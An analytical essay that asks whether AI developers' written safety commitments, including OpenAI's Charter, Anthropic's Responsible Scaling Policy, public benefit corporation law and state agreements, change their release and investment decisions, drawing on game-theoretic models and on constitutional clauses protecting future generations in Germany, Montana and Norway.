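# Whether written safety commitments change what AI developers release and how they invest

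## What written safety commitments do AI developers make?

In its Charter, a page of principles published in 2018, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI left the remaining details to "case-by-case agreements".

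AI developers have made many written commitments, meaning published statements of what they will do, will not do or will prioritize. Some are a single line on a tax form, others are long policies on testing, and a few are agreements that a court can enforce. Whether a commitment makes a developer more careful depends partly on who can legally change it and who can sue over it.

### Mission statements, charters and safety frameworks

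OpenAI's nonprofit parent describes its mission every year in a filing to the US tax authority. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions and found that in 2024 the organisation cut the statement from several sentences to one, which gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and does not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to the company's restructuring. Mission statements like this are preamble-level text. They state an aim but set no specific duty and name no enforcer, and the organisation can reword them at will.

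Nearly the same words also appear in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it, where they have more force because state officials can enforce them. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, pointed out that the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act to protect a charity's stated purpose.

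The Charter goes further than a mission statement because it names an action OpenAI must take and roughly when. According to *Not for Private Gain*, investors and employees also signed agreements from 2019 that the for-profit arm's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the cost of their stakes. These agreements protected OpenAI against complaints from its investors, but on their face they gave the public no right to sue. OpenAI has since published newer principles on its own authority. In *Our principles*, its chief executive left out the promise to stop and assist (Altman, 2026). He did foresee periods of working with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", and he pledged to be open about when, how and why the principles change.

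A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). By May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3, its eighth version and the fourth since February. Anthropic makes the changes itself and logs them on a public page. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Employees can report breaches of the policy internally. These provisions don't give outsiders a right to sue, which would require a statute.

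### The certificate of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose stated in the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found slightly different wording in the 2021 certificate, which referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement."

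Amending a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation generally requires board approval and a stockholder vote, so whoever controls both can change the text. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, through a single special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

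Suing over the purpose is another matter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter tells directors to balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It then narrows what anyone can do if they fail:

- Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit (§ 365(b)). A purpose that names humanity gives no human being a claim.
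- Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2% (§ 367).
- A safe harbour protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" (§ 365(b)).
- Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance has not, for that reason alone, acted disloyally or in bad faith (§ 365(c)). This matters for money damages, because many companies exempt their directors from paying for mere carelessness.
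- The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders (§ 366).

The ownership threshold is now much easier to meet at Anthropic. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) put the company's value at $800 billion in April 2026, when its shares did not yet trade publicly, so a 2% holding would have cost about $16 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported the listing in November, and $2 million of shares is now enough. Not for Private Gain had warned that stockholders, the only people able to sue, have strong financial reasons to push for profit. That is probably still true of most stockholders, but a small group of safety-minded investors could now afford the shares needed to bring a case.

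They would then face the safe harbour, which a Delaware ruling of July 2026 suggests is hard to overcome. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash to meet its debt terms. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on conditions that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Owners of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without one, and investors with nearly 30% of the stock sued.

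Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price for its stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, who have other interests to weigh, and dismissed the case. Cook left open whether a court could review whether the directors had balanced those interests reasonably. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), the court suggested that the committee's process would have survived the stricter test too.

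The investors made the mistake of complaining only that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. That concerns the stockholders' money, which is one of the three interests, and the complaint did not address how the directors had handled the other two. The investors also could have demanded the company's books and records before suing, but did not. A better-prepared plaintiff might do better, especially against a board that had ignored its public purpose altogether, a case the ruling does not settle.

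Still, the safe harbour would probably protect directors from their investors whether they held back a lucrative model out of caution or released it after an informed but brief look at the risks. Anthropic concedes much of this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it says that the corporate form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. The company gives this as a reason for setting up the Trust.

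### Agreements with attorneys general, and statutes

A US state's attorney general supervises charities on behalf of the people they are meant to serve. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people as "all of humanity". The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, set conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The resulting agreements of October 2025 are much more specific than anything in Delaware's corporate law.

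Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, without the usual balancing against stockholders' returns and other interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, so a concerned citizen would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

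The memorandum also requires the company to publish the Charter, and according to Delaware's announcement, the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. As a result, a state could now arguably try to enforce the promise to stop and assist, which OpenAI made voluntarily and omitted from its newer principles. California must get advance notice of certain changes, but a rewrite of the Charter is not among them, and it is unclear whether OpenAI could simply post a different text.

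Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, but they can renegotiate it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure interfered with selling shares to the public.

Developers can amend every kind of text described here, alone or by negotiation, except a statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. But the developer writes the framework, and can avoid violating a rule in it by changing the rule first, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change.

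### Compliance and effect

Release decisions and investment decisions both matter for judging these texts. A release decision is a choice to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model, or to start or pause its training. An investment decision is a choice about raising money, buying computing power, or dividing money and computing power between safety and other work.

The effect of a commitment is the difference between what the developer decided and what it would have decided had it never written the commitment. Compliance is whether the decision matches the text of the commitment. If a developer promises two weeks of safety testing before each release but would have tested for three weeks anyway, it complies fully and the promise has no effect. Another developer might promise eight weeks and test for five, when it would have tested for only two without the promise. It has broken its promise,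 but the promise has still led to three extra weeks of testing.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. This was a breach, but the policy had still changed the company's behaviour if it would otherwise have tested less often. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Whether or not that reason is sound, the change also made the policy easier to comply with, because it required less frequent testing.

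Investors can also influence what developers commit to in writing. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without its written commitments. Comparing a developer that has a strong text with one that has a weak text is a poor substitute, because the two probably differ in other ways, possibly including their founders' beliefs. People who worry about AI are more likely to write a cautious certificate, and also more likely to delay a model with or without one. At Anthropic the co-founders still hold most of the general votes, so either their convictions or the certificate could explain a delay.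 Altman later said that OpenAI hesitated to release the weights (trained parameters) of its early language model GPT-2 because of nervousness about the effects on society, and he did not mention the Charter.

Customers also put pressure on developers, in different directions. Desmarais reported that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. After OpenAI signed its own military contract, some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. Such customers give a developer a commercial reason for restraint, whatever its certificate contains. Others may prefer fewer restrictions. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would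 rethink their guardrails as they face more competition from Chinese models that are likely to answer anything.

The effect of regulators is harder to separate from the effect of written commitments. OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business, then gave up that plan after Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta intervened. They had this power because OpenAI's founders had set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with a charitable purpose in its certificate. Anthropic's certificate also states a public purpose, but Anthropic is not a nonprofit, and no attorney general supervises it as a charity.

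## Why would a company keep a promise that has become costly?

A developer gets much of the benefit of a safety promise soon after making it. Recruits join, regulators relax a little, and the company looks responsible. Most of the burden comes later, when a model is ready to sell before the promised safeguards are. By then the recruits have joined and the regulators have turned to other things, so keeping the promise may bring the company little further benefit.

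### Plans that stop being worth following

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to live there and announces that it will never build levees. If people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build on the plain anyway, and the government then builds the levees.

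Kydland and Prescott stressed that the policymakers in such cases need not be stupid, evil or short-sighted. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but nothing makes the later policymaker consider how people's earlier actions depended on what they expected the decision to be. An AI developer faces the same problem. Its promise to hold back a dangerous model is useful because others rely on it in advance, and they have already done so by the time the model exists.

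The government in the flood-plain case wants the same thing throughout, but a company's goals may also change as new investors arrive and executives leave. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in individuals. In one of his examples, a man knows he will want to watch the late movie and would rather not, so he asks for a hotel room without a television.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, pointed out that the law gives little help to people who want to bind themselves. A legally binding promise needs an addressee, who can always release the person who made it. A promise to oneself is therefore only a vow, which no court will enforce. Somebody must also have an interest in enforcing the promise. A lender will chase an unpaid debt without prompting from the state, but nobody has a reason to enforce a neighbour's vow to do twenty push-ups before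 breakfast.

A safety framework that a developer writes for itself is much closer to a vow than to a contract, because it is made to everyone and nobody in particular has the right to hold the developer to it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, by contrast, was made with the state's attorney general, who can sue but can also agree to easier terms.

The political theorist Jon Elster once described constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Elster (2000) largely gave up that view in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors try to constrain other people, never themselves. Elster thought the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and noted that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their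 ears.

Some developers' commitments fit Seip's remark. For example, the charitable purpose in the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's nonprofit later constrained investors and executives who had not written it. Such commitments may last longer because the people they constrain cannot change them. A policy that the same executives write, follow and amend depends on their continued goodwill.

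### What could hold a company to its word

The most obvious reason is a legal penalty. A company considering a breach weighs the gain against the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a leading model can earn, even if enforcement were certain. A court order halting a release would deter a company more than a fine, because it would take away the gain from the breach.

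A company that breaks a promise also stands to lose its reputation. Political scientists have studied a close parallel, the threats that national leaders make in a crisis. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that leaders who publicly back down face "audience costs", meaning punishment by their own citizens. That risk gives opponents reason to take the threat seriously. By the same logic, a developer could make its promise believable by announcing it prominently to people who would punish a retreat.

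In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to leave themselves a way out, and citizens cared more about whether they liked the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Customers who want a new model will probably be just as forgiving of a company that breaks its promise and releases the model early.

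This evidence is hard to interpret, though, because leaders who foresee large audience costs avoid backing down. Researchers therefore rarely see leaders punished for it, as Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco explained in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018). The same would be true of AI developers. If few companies are punished for breaking promises, that could mean that nobody cares about the promises, or that companies fear punishment so much that they only promise what they were going to do anyway.

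Staff may be harder to placate than customers when a company drops a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If they would leave when Anthropic dropped the practice, and rivals are eager to hire them, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep it. But Amodei has an interest in saying this, and his account of why people join is weaker evidence about whether they would quit. Employees who own shares also gain when the company releases a profitable model, which may give them a reason to stay.

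A veto, unlike a penalty, changes who makes the decision. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can refuse a release, it does not need to threaten the company with a loss. Whether the veto works depends largely on who appoints the committee's members, whether they see the evidence in time, and whether they share in the profits. Schelling mentioned a milder device, compulsory delay, which stops an impulse that passes before the waiting period ends.

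Finally, rivals may adopt the same standard. Amodei wrote that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argued that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. A shared standard that rests only on imitation could therefore be abandoned quickly.

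### A simple model

Most of these considerations fit into one inequality. Let G be what the company gains by abandoning its promise. It can do so by breaking the promise openly or by amending the text first. Breaking it costs pF + T, where p is the chance of enforcement, F the penalty and T the value of the trust it would lose among customers, staff and others. Amending it costs A, which includes any approvals, delay and bad publicity. The promise holds as long as

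G < min(pF + T, A).

The company compares its gain with the cheaper of the two exits.

In an invented example, a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. Breaking the promise would cost it $150 million in lost trust, plus a 10% chance of a $1 million legal penalty, which adds only $100,000 to the expected cost. With a total expected cost of $150.1 million, the company would be $50.1 million worse off. Amending the policy first would cost $30 million and leave the company $70 million better off, so it would amend the promise rather than break it.

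Making the penalty for a breach ten times larger would change nothing, because the company would amend the promise rather than break it. To keep the promise in place, amending it would have to cost more than $100 million. Even this could fail if the company can hide what it does. If outsiders had only an even chance of discovering a breach, the expected loss of trust would be $75 million, and a company facing a very expensive amendment would do better to break the promise quietly. So if a policy is hard to amend and outsiders can't see what the company does, the company could break the policy in secret instead of revising it publicly.

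A shared standard reduces the gain from an early release. If rivals had to finish the same tests, fewer customers would go elsewhere during the delay, and that gain might be only $20 million. The company would then keep its promise even if the penalty and the cost of amending the promise stayed the same.

If the company would have run the tests anyway, G is zero or negative, and the company keeps the promise, but the promise has no effect on what it does. The model treats the cost of amendment as fixed, but in practice it may fall as revisions become routine. Anthropic put versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect within ten weeks in the spring and summer of 2026. It publishes a marked-up comparison with each version, which lets outsiders check what changed. But readers who see a new version every month or so may pay less attention to each one, even when it contains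 an important change.

### Two developers and a competitor clause

The gain from abandoning a promise depends on what rivals do. The table below uses invented payoffs in which each developer prefers caution only if the other is cautious too. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
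| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If company B is cautious, company A gets a payoff of 4 from caution and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from caution and 2 from racing. Both companies do best when both are cautious, but if both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone. A should choose caution only if it thinks there is at least a two in three chance that B will too.

A competitor clause relaxes a developer's commitments depending on what its rivals do. Suppose A promises to be cautious unless B races, and can see and match B's choice at once. A can no longer end up with nothing, so it can safely make this promise however little it trusts B. In this game, the clause also makes racing less attractive to B, which would get 2 from racing because A would race too, instead of the 3 it would get if A had promised caution unconditionally. B gets 4 from caution.

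The clause has an even larger effect if racing alone is the best outcome for B. If the numbers are monthly profits and the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, B would exploit an unconditional promise. Under the clause, a racing B earns 5 a month until A notices and 2 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 4 for caution. Over a year, B earns more by racing only if it can hide the racing for more than eight months.

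The clause can also do harm. If A wrongly believes that B is racing, both end up racing even though neither wanted to. And if the trigger is loosely defined, such as a rival being "close" to some capability, A can invoke the clause whenever caution becomes expensive.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a much more detailed model of this problem. Two firms choose how fast to develop at each moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. The firms cannot sustain caution when this risk is low, but when it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. The leader would do better to slow down for a while, even if its rival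 never did.

Both racing and caution are equilibria in the range of risk between these, from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. The term g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Faster safety research moves both limits down, which favours caution. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so caution is possible but not assured in more situations when rivals' progress hurts each other more. Even a small loss from slowing down first can be enough to deter a firm from doing so. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so it races.

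In this middle range, the firms can sustain caution if each holds back as long as both always have, and races forever once either departs. This strategy resembles a strict competitor clause. Caution is harder to sustain if each firm sees the other's models only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, caution then generally survives only if the delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reports a related result for firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When such firms cannot monitor each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

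Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms are perfectly rational and care only about profit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how real people played a similar game. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

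The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In the fullest statistical models, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the other player had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns come from exploratory analysis of 338 participants, and each player in the game faced a separate risk, unlike in a disaster that hits everyone. Still, they suggest that a developer's caution may depend more on what its rivals are visibly doing than on the size of the penalty it faces.

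Anthropic recently moved first by putting off pre-training its next model, the initial stage of building it, until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei also called for legislation to cover all frontier developers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objected that American restraint would probably not be enough. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is likely necessary. On this view, even a law that binds every American developer would leave out important rivals.

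### The danger of binding a company to its mistakes

Making promises precise and hard to change has a drawback, because developers write their policies before they know which tests work or which capabilities will turn out to be dangerous. A company that bound itself tightly in 2023 might now be spending its safety budget on the wrong things. Anthropic defends the revisions to its policy partly on these grounds, saying that risk governance in a fast-moving field should be "iterative".

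Schelling took the same worry seriously about people who bind themselves, because the later self sometimes knows better. Someone who has agreed to pay a penalty for smoking might later learn that they are terminally ill, or that a harmless tobacco has come on the market. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A developer's staff and regulators face a similar question when executives say that an old promise no longer makes sense.

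Outsiders often cannot know why a company changed a safety commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) followed updates at xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some changes made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Some of these changes may have reflected real learning, but an observer could not tell without published reasons. Anthropic did explain why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. An explanation helps, but a company can usually find a respectable reason for a change that is also profitable.

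Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and institutions that make changing those rules difficult and time-consuming "in all but emergency situations". One suggestion was that new rules take effect only after two years. Changing Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing requires two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament, which is difficult but has been done.

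For an AI developer, two years is probably too long. But suppose that a company could tighten its policy at once, while any weakening took effect six months after publication. A company that had found a real mistake would still benefit from correcting it, but one that wanted to release a particular model next week would gain much less, because the opportunity might have passed. The delay would therefore help separate real corrections from opportunistic changes, without anyone having to judge the company's motives.

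This reply is only partly satisfactory. Following a bad rule for six months could be harmful if the rule diverted staff from a more serious danger. The delay would therefore need an exception for emergencies, but a company's executives could always describe competition as an emergency, so someone else would need to decide when the exception applied. Delay also does little when a promise puts a company at a lasting disadvantage, because the gain from dropping it will still be there in six months.

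### Conditions for an effect

The model and the game suggest five conditions under which a written commitment is more likely to change a decision. Outside enforcement and a difficult amendment process work only together, because a company that wants to escape a commitment will break it or amend it, whichever is easier. Each condition also implies something to look for in the record.

- Precision: two informed outsiders would agree on whether the company had broken the promise. Where the text is precise, a company under pressure should have to delay, amend or visibly breach. Where it is vague, the company can reinterpret it and carry on.
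- An outside enforcer: someone who does not profit from a breach can sue or block the decision. If this matters, behaviour should change when the enforcer gains its powers, even if the wording of the promise stays the same.
- Costly amendment: the company needs another body's consent, or must wait, before it can weaken the text. Where amendment is cheap, revisions should tend to come shortly before the old text would have stopped something the company wanted to do.
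- Observability: outsiders can discover a breach soon enough to respond. Companies should then keep their promises about public releases better than those about training and internal use, which are harder to see.
- Rivals under the same rule: competitors face the same restriction and cannot easily escape it. Developers should hold back for longer when their rivals must do so too, and promises that bind only one company should weaken after a competitor pulls ahead.

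## Do constitutional clauses for future generations change what governments do?

Many constitutions name future generations as people whose interests the state must respect or consider. Like AI developers' safety commitments, these provisions, called posterity clauses, are meant to protect people who mostly cannot sue, vote or complain when a government ignores the clauses. Some are more than thirty years old, so courts have had time to rule on them and governments to respond.

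### How common the clauses are, and who can use them

*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler, 2021) examined all 196 written national constitutions and found references to future generations in 81 of them (41%). In a 2022 Verfassungsblog article of the same title, Araujo and Koessler explained that until 1989 most of these references were in preambles, next to words like "liberty" and "justice". Since then, drafters have increasingly put them in the body of the constitution and linked them to the environment, and most are now duties on the state.

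A preamble usually only declares aims. A state objective, which some lawyers call a directive principle, tells the government what to pursue but normally gives nobody a right to sue over it. A justiciable right is one that a court can rule on and enforce. These categories can overlap, because a judge can use an objective to interpret an existing right.

Belderbos (2025), in *Constitutional Protections for Future Generations Among EU Member States*, found that 15 of the 27 EU countries have a constitutional provision on future generations or sustainable development, and that these provisions differ greatly in enforceability. Belgium's Constitutional Court cannot test laws directly against the country's 2007 clause. Since a 2016 judgment, it can consider the clause when it reviews laws against other rights, such as the right to a healthy environment, but it leaves the legislature wide discretion.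 Austria's provision binds every level of government, but individuals cannot enforce it directly. When twelve children and young people challenged the country's climate law, the Constitutional Court dismissed their case on procedural grounds.

The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli thought that existing clauses were too vague for judges to enforce. In *Green Constitutionalism* (2007), Ekeli proposed a "posterity provision" that would protect only the natural resources critical to meeting basic physiological needs. It would also include procedural rules meant to make officials consider the long term and to improve public debate about it. Ekeli kept the scope narrow partly because we know very little about what people will want in two hundred years, but can be almost certain that they will need drinkable water and soil that grows food.

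### Should one generation bind the next?

A clause that is hard to amend restricts the future generations it is supposed to help. It can also lock in its drafters' mistakes, as a company's safety policy can. If a 1950s constitution had guaranteed posterity a large reserve of coal, it would now be protecting the wrong thing. Even if the drafters guessed correctly, later citizens would still be bound by a rule they never agreed to and could not easily change. *Constitutions and Future Generations* (2008) describes a "fundamental tension" between two kinds of concern for future generations.

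Ekeli's narrow provision deals with the first problem better than the second. Broader wording would let judges adapt the clause as circumstances change, but it would also give unelected judges more power and make breaches harder to identify. Alternatively, the clause could expire unless each generation renewed it. That would respect later citizens' freedom to choose, but it would weaken the clause's main advantage over ordinary policy, which is durability. A firm deciding whether to build a low-carbon steelworks, for example, wants to know that the emissions target will still exist in thirty years.

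A defender of strict amendment rules can reply that the rules mostly restrain politicians facing an election, and that they slow later generations down but still let citizens change the clause if enough of them agree. This seems right for a clause that a two-thirds majority can amend, but is much less convincing for one that nobody can amend.

### Germany's climate ruling

Germany added Article 20a to its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1994. In the translation quoted by Universal Rights Group's *No more procrastination on climate change, says German Constitutional Court*, the article begins "Mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations" and requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The article is a state objective, so nobody can bring a constitutional complaint based on it alone.

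The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits up to that date. A group of mostly young people and environmental associations challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court. According to the court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the judges held that the Act violated fundamental rights because it did not sufficiently specify reductions from 2031 onwards. They rejected the rest of the complaints.

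The court reasoned that Article 20a obliges the state to take climate action, so Germany can emit only a limited amount more. The more it emits before 2030, the less it can emit afterwards, and the more sudden the later cuts must be. Almost everything people do, from heating a home to travelling, still causes emissions, so sudden cuts would severely restrict the freedom of people who are young today. The Act already threatened that freedom because it allowed generous emissions until 2030 without planning for the years after.

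The young complainants therefore won on the basis of their own rights. The judges used Article 20a as a step in the argument but did not find that the Act had breached it. In the headnotes to its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court did recognise that the state's duty to protect life and health can include "an objective duty to protect future generations", meaning a duty that the state has although no unborn person holds a matching right.

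The legislature had until the end of 2022 to amend the law (Bodle and Sina 2021, *The German Federal Constitutional Court's Decision on the Climate Change Act*). The government proposed a new version within two weeks of the ruling's publication, and parliament passed it in June 2021. The amended law raised the 2030 emissions reduction target from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040, and moved the climate neutrality deadline from 2050 to 2045.

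Germany probably would have made some of these changes without the ruling. The judges had objected to the missing plan for the years after 2030, but had not demanded a stricter target for 2030 itself. The EU had already agreed to raise its own 2030 target from 40% to 55%, which would have required more from Germany. A federal election was also due in September, and the Greens were doing well in the polls. The ruling is the best explanation for the speed of the change and for the new targets after 2030, but a weaker one for the tougher 2030 target.

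In 2024 the governing coalition kept the targets but weakened the rules for meeting them. Under the old law, if a sector such as transport exceeded its annual limit, the responsible ministry had to propose a remedy within three months. Now the government has to act only if projections show, two years in a row, that the country's total emissions up to 2030 will be too high. The transport ministry, which had been missing its limits, benefited most. Abandoning the targets after such a famous ruling would have been embarrassing, while few voters would notice a change to the procedure.

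Four young tenants and the association Deutsche Umwelthilfe have brought a complaint against a new buildings law, which they say would allow fossil-fuel heating for decades more (Kirchner, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, 2026). The environmental association BUND and other complainants from the 2021 case followed at the end of November with a challenge to three laws (Rhein-Zeitung, *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, 2026). BUND objects in particular to a law on capturing and storing carbon dioxide, which it expects to prolong the use of fossil fuels.

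### Montana and Norway

Montana's 1972 constitution is more direct than Germany's. It lists a clean and healthful environment among people's inalienable rights, and it requires the state and each person to maintain and improve it "for present and future generations". State law still prohibited agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines and power plants.

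Sixteen young people challenged the prohibition in *Held v. Montana*. They won at trial in August 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision six to one in December 2024. The ruling allowed agencies to consider emissions but did not order them to refuse any permit.

Montana's legislature responded to the plaintiffs' victory in 2025. One new law provided for greenhouse gas assessments of certain fossil-fuel projects. Another prevented agencies from refusing a permit, or attaching conditions to it, on the basis of an environmental review. A third generally barred the state from setting air-quality standards stricter than the federal ones. Agencies may now have to calculate the emissions from a new mine and then approve it however high they are. The case is well known around the world, but it has so far had little effect on what gets built in Montana.

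Ziaja (2026), in *Why Constitutional Environmental Rights Don't Matter*, collected data on how environmental rights in US state constitutions affect civil servants' daily work, and concluded that these rights have no direct impact on the people who manage natural resources. An older legal rule, the public trust doctrine, does influence these officials significantly. It treats waters and some other resources as property that the state holds in trust for the public. Ziaja thinks training, litigation and better-funded agencies could give the newer rights more influence.

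Article 112 of Norway's constitution gives every person a right to a healthy environment and says that the use of natural resources should safeguard this right for future generations. Environmental organisations used it to challenge oil exploration licences that the government awarded in the Barents Sea in 2016, but they lost at every level of court. As Verfassungsblog recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the article is more than a declaration of principle, but that "the threshold is very high" for judges to enforce it. The judges were especially reluctant to overrule decisions that parliament had considered, and the government continued to award licences.

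The defeat still helped the organisations. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could wait to assess emissions from burning the oil abroad until it decided whether to approve production. In January 2024 Oslo District Court held that the approvals of three North Sea fields were invalid because the ministry had not assessed those emissions. The state appealed. Judges in Norway, like those in Montana, were more willing to make officials assess a harm than to stop them from causing it.

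### A rule with a number in it

Supporters of Germany's limit on public borrowing usually defend it as protecting future generations from inherited debt, though the limit does not mention them. Since 2009 the Basic Law has limited the federal government's structural deficit, the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency.

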